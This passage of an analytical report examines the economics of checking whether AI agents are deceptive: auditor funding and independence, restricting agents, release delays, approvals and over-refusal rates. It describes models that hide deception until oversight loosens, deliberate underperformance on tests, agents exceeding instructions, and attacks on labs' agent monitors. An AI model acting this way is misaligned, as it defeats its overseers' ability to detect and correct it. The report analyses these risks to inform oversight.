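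Narrower audits can be much cheaper. METR's *Updates* describes one employee who spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks and with similar success. A few weeks of a skilled attacker's time may be the best-value way for a payment-agent vendor to test its monitoring.

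Keeping an auditing organisation in business costs far more than any of these projects. METR sought about $5 million for each of its lines of work in 2026, including assessing the risks at AI companies, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR reports that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for work that also includes research on AI capabilities.

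The largest sum so far comes from a commercial arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. This money is for building the capacity to evaluate AI and is not the price of an audit.

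These are mostly fixed costs, so the cost per customer depends heavily on how many customers there are. If the developer of the model behind the payment agent passed on a $400,000 audit in full, it would add $400 to each of 1,000 contracts. The developer would need 20,000 contracts to bring that down to $20, which is the entire value of an honest contract in the worked example. If it spent $200 million a year, it would need 10 million contracts to reach the same $20. A leading developer might have that many, but a start-up training its own model would not.

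Besides any fee, an audit takes up the developer's staff time and creates a security risk. OpenAI's staff had to answer questions and collect data for the investigators during what METR calls an unusually busy period. Sharing confidential information with an auditor also gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which they probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a developer deciding how much to share has to consider that a later attempt might succeed.

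### What auditors can see and what they can publish

Developers' terms for admitting auditors changed quickly during 2026. In the spring, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning, but controlled which confidential details METR could disclose.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a more limited review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, though METR made small changes after Anthropic commented.

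Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero points out in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require some redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

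The four organisations that OpenAI named in November each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can see | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
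| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Over 1,000 transcripts, including the models' reasoning | Set the dates in scope, and could redact non-public information |
| METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact, and did so heavily |
| METR's team at Anthropic since October | Much of what an employee sees | No veto, but can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

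The eleven weeks at Anthropic are a good test of these terms, although the subject was the speed of AI research, not deception. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

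METR reports that Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help other companies develop AI faster. This is plausible, because METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and rivals would like to know how. But a company with embarrassing results could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell the two companies apart, which is the pooling problem again.

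METR's right to describe the gaps helps with this problem, because METR has read the redacted material and the public hasn't. Readers can infer that nothing in it contradicts METR's conclusions, but only if they trust METR. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

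Even so, the public learned more because of this access. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers from it to calculate that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

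Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate, but it doesn't show readers how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor with access to a company's documents can catch this kind of misleading wording, which customers can't detect without that access.

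Granting access can be evidence that a developer is honest. A developer with damaging results in its files has more to lose from letting an auditor read them, so it should be less willing to sign a contract that gives it no veto. Granting access is weaker evidence that the model is honest, because a developer that doesn't know its model is deceptive has no such reason to refuse.

### When the client pays the auditor

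Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In its announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it. A month later, its published criteria for evaluators included owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially.

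Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so it could afford to lose this one. Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the work, may depend on it more. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and would earn less from this if its evaluators concluded that leading models were unsafe.

The danger of having the client pay is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an auditor earns a yearly fee *f* from a developer and discovers that the developer's model is deceptive. If it reports this, the developer drops it with probability *h*. If it stays silent, someone exposes the failure with probability *e* and the auditor loses *L*. With δ as the weight on next year's income, reporting the truth pays if

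*eL* > *h*δ*f*/(1 − δ).

With a fee of $1 million, δ = 0.9 and an even chance of being dropped (*h* = 0.5), the right-hand side is $4.5 million. If the chance of exposure, *e*, is 5%, the auditor must stand to lose over $90 million for honesty to be more profitable. A well-hidden deception lowers *e* and so raises that amount. If somebody other than the developer chooses and pays the auditor, *h* is close to zero, and even a small penalty for a false report is enough.

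The best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must have their emissions audited every year, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with 473 of these plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

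Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because the operators expected the regulator to receive accurate readings.

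A change like this could also help with payment agents. In the earlier example, 855 honest agents and 10 deceptive ones passed the month of test invoices. If the vendors paid the auditors, and the auditors reported three-quarters of all failures as passes, about 926 honest agents and 40 deceptive ones would get a certificate. Deceptive agents would then make up 4.1% of certified agents, just above the 4% at which honest vendors have to leave the market. If central payment cut these false passes by 80%, as in Gujarat, the deceptive share would fall to 1.8% and the honest vendors could stay.

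Two features of the Gujarat experiment make it less encouraging for AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from the repeat measurements. The repeat measurements also worked because a second engineer could get an accurate reading from the same chimney, whereas a second auditor testing a deceptive agent may see the same good behaviour as the first. Central payment therefore addresses the problem of auditors hiding what they find, but it doesn't help them detect deception they would otherwise miss.

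A carelessly issued certificate can be worse than none. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Edelman studied the seals that websites buy to show they can be trusted. Edelman checked certified sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested popular sites for spam and harmful downloads. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. Sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, a rival issuer, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

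Doubtful sites had much more to gain from a seal than well-known, reputable ones. Because TRUSTe did little to verify its customers, doubtful sites could get the seal as cheaply as anyone else, which breaks Spence's condition. BBBOnLine's better result suggests that seals as such were not the problem. If a certificate for payment agents were as bad as TRUSTe's, more than 10% of certified agents would be deceptive when 5% of uncertified agents were, and a buyer would do well to avoid the certified ones.

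Edelman's data don't show whether the seals made sites behave worse or only attracted bad ones, and a privacy seal involves much less scrutiny than a team of evaluators inside a company. But the result is a reason to be wary of voluntary certification when the issuer earns money from each certificate and the buyer can't see how strict it is.

To reduce these dangers, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. One way would be a levy on all developers, so that developers would still pay for audits but no developer could reward an auditor for a pass.

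METR avoids the problem by relying on donations. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Donors cover most of the cost, and the public gets the results for free. Donations can support a few teams that examine the largest developers, but donors probably wouldn't pay for audits of 1,000 payment-agent vendors.

### Can a small nonprofit check a large developer?

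In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting METR's evaluators inside the company and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR would often have to withdraw by the same standard. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Readers who see a disclosure know to be careful, but they can't tell whether a friendship softened the report's findings.

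Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which are developers' main product. The objection seems weak for an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where the investigators used the tokens to read OpenAI's own transcripts. It is stronger for METR's other research, which it would otherwise have to buy tokens for. An evaluator that lost its free tokens after a harsh report would have to find money to replace them.

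Gyges also complains about METR's donors, tracing $10 million of its funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND. RAND had received money from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof. METR has $71 million in new commitments from many donors, so it probably doesn't depend on any one grant of this size.

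METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are the best evidence against the charge of softness. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic again, about the warning threshold, but agreed that the overall risk was low. We don't yet know what would happen if METR's verdict could stop a developer from releasing a valuable product.

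The point about dismissal is harder to answer, because METR partly concedes it. In its report on the OpenAI investigation, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with developers. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and METR writes that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The formula above describes this situation well if *f* is the value of access instead of a fee, since an auditor that takes no money can still lose access.

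Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic set out METR's new terms, which include a right to publish without a veto. This is an improvement because Anthropic can no longer suppress a finding it dislikes. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, with some harm to its reputation, whereas bank supervisors can return without the bank's permission. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, but it could keep that pledge and still replace METR with another evaluator.

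Only a government can give an auditor that kind of standing, for instance by licensing verifiers and requiring developers to use them. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants who audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need a government's approval.

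How large an auditor needs to be depends partly on what it is expected to do. Gyges says METR has about 35 staff, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a handful work on evaluating models. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. One or two of them working for three weeks found holes in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a small team can find important problems. But it can't watch everything a large developer does, and "embedded supervision" suggests something closer to that, as does the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

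METR's published work also covers few companies. From March to early November 2026, METR lists eight reviews and tests of particular companies' models, reports or monitoring systems, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. The list omits some of METR's work, such as its spring report on four developers, but most companies that build on these models have never been reviewed by a comparable organization.

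Accenture could supply the staff that METR lacks, which is a fair argument for hiring it. But for now Accenture takes the client's money, which METR refuses. Using both is better than using either alone, provided that METR can examine the same evidence as Accenture and contradict it in public.

### Claims too vague to check

Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the debate about who should verify developers' claims overlooks an earlier problem, which is that developers rarely say anything precise enough to verify (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Their statements about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. The field also has no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control. A company may report good scores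 on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to do well on those tests.

If that is right, even an independent and well-paid auditor would have little to certify. Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence however they can and publish as much of it as possible. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, since they want auditors to set their own measures and not just confirm those a company has picked. But they would still have auditors verify claims and compare a company with standards, and Cotra doubts that the field knows enough yet to write good standards.

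Brundage and colleagues could reply that some claims are already precise. A developer can state that it didn't train on a model's written reasoning, that its monitors read every action of its internal agents, or that nobody dropped a failed test from a report. An auditor with access to the records can check each of these claims without first deciding how to measure deception. But these claims are about the company's conduct, and the customer of a payment agent mainly wants to know how the agent behaves.

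An auditor can test a specific claim, but not a general assurance such as "Our agent is trustworthy." For example, a vendor could claim that all 3,000 payments an auditor picked at random from the agent's real work last month matched an order. The auditor can check that against the suppliers' and banks' records. A clean result would put a low upper limit on that month's rate of bad payments, though it would not rule out one very large theft next year.

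Cotra's case for publishing evidence also applies to choosing an auditor. If evaluators have to explain what they relied on and how they analysed it, other researchers can tell which ones are competent and which are merely friendly to the developer, so a developer gains less by hiring a friendly one. Outsiders would have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment. Cotra believes that METR's report on the OpenAI incident came fairly close to this standard, though METR didn't publish its prompts and code, and OpenAI limited how much of the models' reasoning it could quote. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from that reasoning, and OpenAI let METR publish 30 of them word for word.

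The eleven weeks at Anthropic fell much further short. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its conclusions, but readers mostly could not see the most informative evidence. METR also found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so its conclusions depended heavily on its own judgment. To check METR's interpretation, an outside scientist would have to ask someone else who had been inside, which at present mostly means an Anthropic employee.

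## Restricted capability as a cost borne by honest systems

Even a careful audit may leave a customer unsure whether an agent is deceptive. The customer can still use the agent but restrict it, so that a deceptive one could do less damage. A firm might let its payment agent handle only invoices below $5,000 from existing suppliers, or have a person approve every payment. An honest agent has to work under the same limits, because the firm can't tell that it is honest.

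### When to restrict

Let *p* be the probability that a system is deceptive and *H* the harm that a restriction would prevent if it is. Let *L* be the value of the use that the restriction would give up if the system is honest. The restriction is worthwhile if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

The left side is the harm the restriction avoids on average, and the right side is the value of the lost use.

Suppose the $5,000 limit would prevent $300 of the $400 loss from a deceptive payment agent. The firm would have to pay its larger invoices by hand, which makes an honest agent worth $6 less. If the share of deceptive agents, *p*, is 5%, the limit prevents an average of $15 of harm per contract and loses $5.70 of value, so the firm should impose it. The harm prevented equals the value lost when *p* is about 2%. A test that deceptive agents can't recognise lowers *p* to 1.2%, and the firm could then lift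 the limit. If they can recognise the test, *p* stays at 5% and the firm should keep the limit.

This limit also keeps honest vendors in business. Without it, buyers would pay at most $75, which is below an honest vendor's $80 cost. With it, an honest agent is worth $94 and a deceptive one loses the buyer $100, so the most a buyer will pay rises to

0.95 × $94 − 0.05 × $100 = $84.30.

The honest vendor can now earn up to $4.30 per contract, compared with up to $20 if it could prove its honesty for free.

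An honest agent loses $6 of value under the limit whether or not any deceptive agent exists. If buyers believe that *p* is 5%, they will impose the limit on all 1,000 agents, even if that belief is wrong.

| | 50 agents are deceptive | No agents are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Lost use per honest agent | $6 | $6 |
| Lost use, all honest agents | $5,700 | $6,000 |
| Harm prevented | $15,000 | $0 |

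Buyers who limit what an honest AI system can do would lift the limit if they knew the system was honest, but the limit makes its honesty harder to confirm. For example, an agent that has never handled a $50,000 invoice has no record of handling one honestly.

### Delaying or withholding a model

Not releasing a model is the most complete restriction. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is well documented, though it is not a pure case of restricting an honest system, because tests had found faults. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's safety head also said that the model had improved on "laziness", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Colaco, 2026). The decision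 therefore spared customers a riskier model, but they also lost its greater persistence on tasks.

A month before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI paused some work and slowed the model down because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. The doubt was about what the model could do, not whether it was hiding anything, but the two are connected because a developer that can't rule out deliberate underperformance can't fully trust a low score on a cyber test.

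In September, OpenAI went further and paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont quotes the company as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

Anthropic's delay is closer to a restriction based only on doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

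People disagree about how much the delay matters. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The company could lose six weeks of its lead with one model while postponing dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

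A delay prevents harm only if the developer uses the time to find or fix something, so the case for a delay depends heavily on what the developer can learn in that time. As an invented example, suppose a six-week delay costs a developer $600 million, and there is a 1% chance that its new model is dangerously deceptive. If the extra work would certainly catch the deception, the delay is worthwhile when the harm would exceed about $59 billion. If the work would catch it only one time in ten, that threshold rises to about $590 billion.

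Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much a developer gives up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter notes that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. If the first commenter is right, the delay is weak evidence of caution under Spence's condition, because a careless developer could have announced it without giving up much.

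Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants legislation to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect of such waits if developers kept to them as AI took over more of AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
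|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, so the true delays could be very different. A waiting period applies to every significantly more capable model, however well it does in its tests, so the delays would be just as long if all the models were honest.

A developer that restricts itself may also lose customers to one that doesn't. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position. It wants developers to agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. This would protect a careful developer from losing ground to rivals that adopted the same rules, but customers would still have to wait for the better model.

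### Approvals and narrow permissions

Human approval lets a customer use an agent without letting it act alone. Suppose a payment contract covers 100 invoices, and an employee who costs $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all costs $25, more than the $20 of value an honest contract creates. Checking only the ten largest costs $2.50.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it edits files or runs most commands. In *Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. In those cases the agent waited and the user may have stopped to read the request, but the result was the same as if the agent had never asked. We can't tell how many of the other 7% of requested actions would have done harm.

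Users also require approval less often as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so tiredness probably doesn't fully explain the change. They seem to have switched from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

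An approval given without thought has a cost but little benefit. If a reviewer notices only a fraction *d* of the harmful actions, the harm avoided falls from *pH* to *dpH*. In the payment example, where a bad payment does $300 of harm, a reviewer who catches only one in five avoids $3 of harm per contract on average, so even a $6 approval process would not be worthwhile. A deceptive agent can lower *d* further if it writes the summary that the reviewer reads, so the reviewer needs to see the original invoice and order, which takes longer.

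Narrow permissions work even when nobody is watching. A payment agent that can pay only existing suppliers can't send money to a new account, however convincing its explanation. But an honest agent can't pay a new supplier either, even when a quick payment would earn a discount. Narrow permissions and approval requirements can also replace each other. In 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

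### Refusals that catch legitimate users

Refusals usually reflect doubt about the user's honesty rather than the model's. A request for help with a computer virus may come from a criminal or from someone defending a hospital's network. If the model can't tell which, its developer may train it to refuse both, and the defender goes without help because criminals make the same request.

Röttger and colleagues measured this in 2023 with *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. The open model Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright and partly refused another 22% when given the paragraph of cautious instructions that its developer originally supplied. Without that paragraph, it refused 14% outright and partly refused 16%, so much of the lost use came from the instructions.

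These questions were chosen to cause mistakes, and wrongful refusals are much rarer in ordinary use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, from 2025, Anthropic tested filters that check what users send and what the model replies. In simulated attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million requests, though the increase was small enough to be chance. Any extra refusals probably fall mainly on people such as biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work resembles what the filters look for, so the rate could be high in a few professions even when the average is low.

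Developers can also restrict who gets access. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, only a limited group of testers could use its strongest cyber functions. In June, the US government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customers needing individual approval, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. A legitimate customer that waits a month for approval loses a month's use. Anthropic has gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, so even customers the filters would never have refused have to wait.

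### Loosening the limits in Utah

A customer or regulator can begin with tight restrictions and loosen them as a system builds a record. Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The AI has to choose from a short list. Physician oversight has three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

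| Patients | What a physician does | What an error-free record would show by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | Error rate probably below 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Error rate probably below 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column uses 95% confidence and assumes that the physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

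The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour and each review takes three minutes, one review costs $7.50, more than the patient's first monthly payment. The first 500 reviews would cost $3,750, which Nolla could easily recover from 10,000 patients at less than 40 cents each. But reviewing every prescription indefinitely would make the service much more expensive. The cost of the early stages is like the loss a new seller takes while building a reputation.

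This seems a sensible way to catch an AI that makes mistakes. A system that confuses acne with a different rash will probably do so within the first 500 patients, and a physician can correct it. The scheme is much weaker against a deceptive system that prescribes well for 500 patients and changes its behaviour afterwards. There is no evidence that Nolla's AI would do this. But a prescribing AI that secretly favoured one company's expensive cream could wait for the third stage and then choose that cream only for patients who might reasonably have received it anyway. A physician who saw a few of these prescriptions each week might find nothing wrong with any of them.

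A firm that used a similar scheme for its payment agent would have the same problem. If every deceptive agent waited until the third stage to misbehave, a clean record would leave the chance of deception at 5%, and the $5,000 limit would still be worth more than it costs.

Waiting requires the system to know roughly which stage it is in. A model that sees one patient at a time may have no count of earlier patients, although its instructions or published descriptions of the pilot could give it clues. The people running the scheme could make waiting harder by changing stages after a random number of cases, or by occasionally returning to full review without notice. They could also loosen approvals but keep limits on the worst thing the system could do. In Utah, the short list of skin treatments sets such a limit, so even an AI that deceived every physician could not prescribe an opioid.

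### Asking a model to accept its limits

Anthropic asks Claude to accept limits of this kind in its constitution for the model, published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its models to think and behave. Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, for example by lying to its developers, sabotaging its work or trying to escape monitoring. It may still object and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not resist correction by illegitimate means.

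The argument begins with the possibility that training has failed and left a model with mistaken values it isn't aware of. In that case, the model's own confidence would not be a reliable guide. The argument also applies to a model whose values are good. Such a model might correctly conclude that defying its overseers would have the best result, and people with the same evidence might agree. But the overseers don't have that evidence, and they can't yet verify a model's motives well enough to tell it apart from a bad model that reaches the same conclusion. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to be a system that people can trust on the evidence they have.

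In the formula, a model that knew it was honest would set its own *p* to zero and count only the lost use. Its overseers have to use their own estimate of *p*, which is the same for every model they can't tell apart. Anthropic accepts that its policy will sometimes prevent a good act. It hopes these losses are small, admits they may not be, and asks Claude to accept them too.

A deceptive model waiting for more freedom would accept the limits as readily as an honest one, so accepting them does not signal honesty. The policy instead reduces the damage if training gave the model bad values but taught it not to resist oversight. It gives no protection if the model only pretends to have learned this.

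### Objections

A restriction imposed because people can't tell whether a model is deceptive could last indefinitely. Anthropic's constitution promises more autonomy as trust grows, but sets no threshold for earning it. If a patient deceptive model would behave exactly like an honest one, more good behaviour can't prove that a model is honest. An honest model would then have to wait for better ways of examining it, and its conduct would do little to speed their development.

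Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much restriction the danger justifies. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, because of its benefits and because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would probably take many years. Both want waiting periods. Lifland also supports letting the government block dangerous models, but expects that officials would have to make contested judgments. The formula can't settle this dispute, because they disagree about its inputs. If *H* includes a catastrophe, a small change in *p* can outweigh almost any amount of lost use.

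A firm frustrated by the $5,000 limit may also switch to a vendor that has no limit, in which case the restriction no longer protects it. If the other vendor's agents are more often deceptive, the firm ends up worse off than if the first vendor had never imposed the limit. This is a good reason to apply the same limits across a market rather than remove them.

The most basic objection is that a model can't bear a cost. When a payment agent is restricted, its vendor loses profit and its customer loses the use of it, so "the cost to an honest system" would be shorthand for costs to people. On this view, a model could bear a cost only if something could be good or bad for it. Some philosophers think this requires conscious experience, such as pleasure or suffering, while others think having desires could be enough. Nobody has shown that current models have conscious experience, and it is unclear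 whether their apparent goals count as desires. Anthropic treats Claude's moral status as uncertain.

If models have interests, an honest model is in a worse position than an honest vendor, because only the vendor can raise its price, find another buyer or leave the market. The model might not mind a delayed release but might mind some other restriction much more. We don't know how to put a dollar value on harm to the model, and adding a guess to *L* would make the formula look more precise than it is. The $6 in the payment example is a loss to the vendor and its customer, whether or not the agent has interests.

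## How the total cost is divided among developers, customers and the public

If a payment limit makes an honest agent worth $6 less, the vendor and the customer could split that $6 loss in any proportion. The same is true of test fees and auditors' bills. The split depends mainly on how the agent's price adjusts, and much less on who is billed.

### Who bears a $10 test fee

Suppose a vendor pays a $10 fee each time its payment agent takes the test that 90% of honest agents pass. The fee keeps deceptive vendors away, so every agent that passes is worth $100 to its buyer.

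If buyers outnumber honest vendors and bid the price up to the full $100, an honest vendor keeps $8 on average, as in the earlier example. It would keep $20 if buyers could tell for free which vendors are honest, so it bears the whole $12 cost of the fee and false rejections.

Now suppose that honest vendors are plentiful and undercut one another until none makes a profit. If buyers could see honesty for free, the price would be $80. With the test, vendors also have to recover their fees, including the fees for agents that failed, so the price is

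$80 + $10/0.9 = $91.11.

A buyer who gets an agent gains $8.89 instead of $20, and one buyer in ten gets nothing because the agent failed. The average gain is again $8, but this time the buyers lose the $12.

| | Price if honesty were visible | Price with the test | Average loss to vendor | Average loss to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers compete for vendors | $100 | $100 | $12 | $0 |
| Vendors compete for buyers | $80 | $91.11 | $0 | $12 |

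Competition between vendors also lowers the test fee needed to deter deception. A deceptive vendor that passes the test earns $40 when buyers pay the full value of $100, but only about $31 when competition lowers the price to $91.11. Any fee above about $5.14 keeps deceptive vendors out when vendors compete, compared with $8 when buyers pay full value.

Most markets fall between these extremes. Economists describe them using elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If *ε*<sub>S</sub> is the elasticity of supply and *ε*<sub>D</sub> the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number, the buyer's share of a small added cost is

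*ε*<sub>S</sub>/(*ε*<sub>S</sub> + *ε*<sub>D</sub>).

The side that can more easily walk away from a contract bears less of the cost. If a 1% rise in price leads vendors to offer 3% more contracts and buyers to want 1% fewer, buyers bear three-quarters of the cost. The test adds $11.11 per contract, so the price rises by about $8.33 and vendors absorb the other $2.78. The loss from the $6 limit is divided in the same proportion, so buyers lose $4.50 and vendors lose $1.50 through a lower price. A firm that has dismissed its accounts staff can't easily stop using its payment agent, so it would probably bear more than a firm that is still deciding whether to buy one.

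### When the invoice does matter

It makes no difference whether buyers or sellers pay an ordinary tax. If buyers paid it instead of sellers, sellers would have to lower their prices, and both sides would end up where they started. It does matter who pays for a test of honesty, because the fee also deters deceptive vendors. If somebody else pays, all 50 deceptive vendors can take the test for free, and 10 will pass.

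| | Vendor pays for the test | Somebody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tested | 950 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the tests | $9,500 | $10,000 |
| Gain from honest contracts | $17,100 | $17,100 |
| Loss from deceptive contracts | $0 | $4,600 |
| What is left for everyone | $7,600 | $2,500 |

A deposit can solve this problem. Suppose a public fund pays for the tests, but each vendor puts down $11 and gets it back if its agent passes. A deceptive vendor would lose an average of $8.80 of its deposit, which is more than its expected profit of at most $8, so it would stay away. An honest vendor would lose an average of $1.10.

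Like the fee, the deposit deters only vendors that know whether their systems are deceptive. If no vendor knows, only $2,500 is left, regardless of who pays.

### Fixed costs and small developers

The cost of auditing a model is mostly fixed, so the cost per task falls as the model performs more tasks. A $10 million audit adds $100 per task if the model performs 100,000 tasks, but only one cent per task if it performs a billion.

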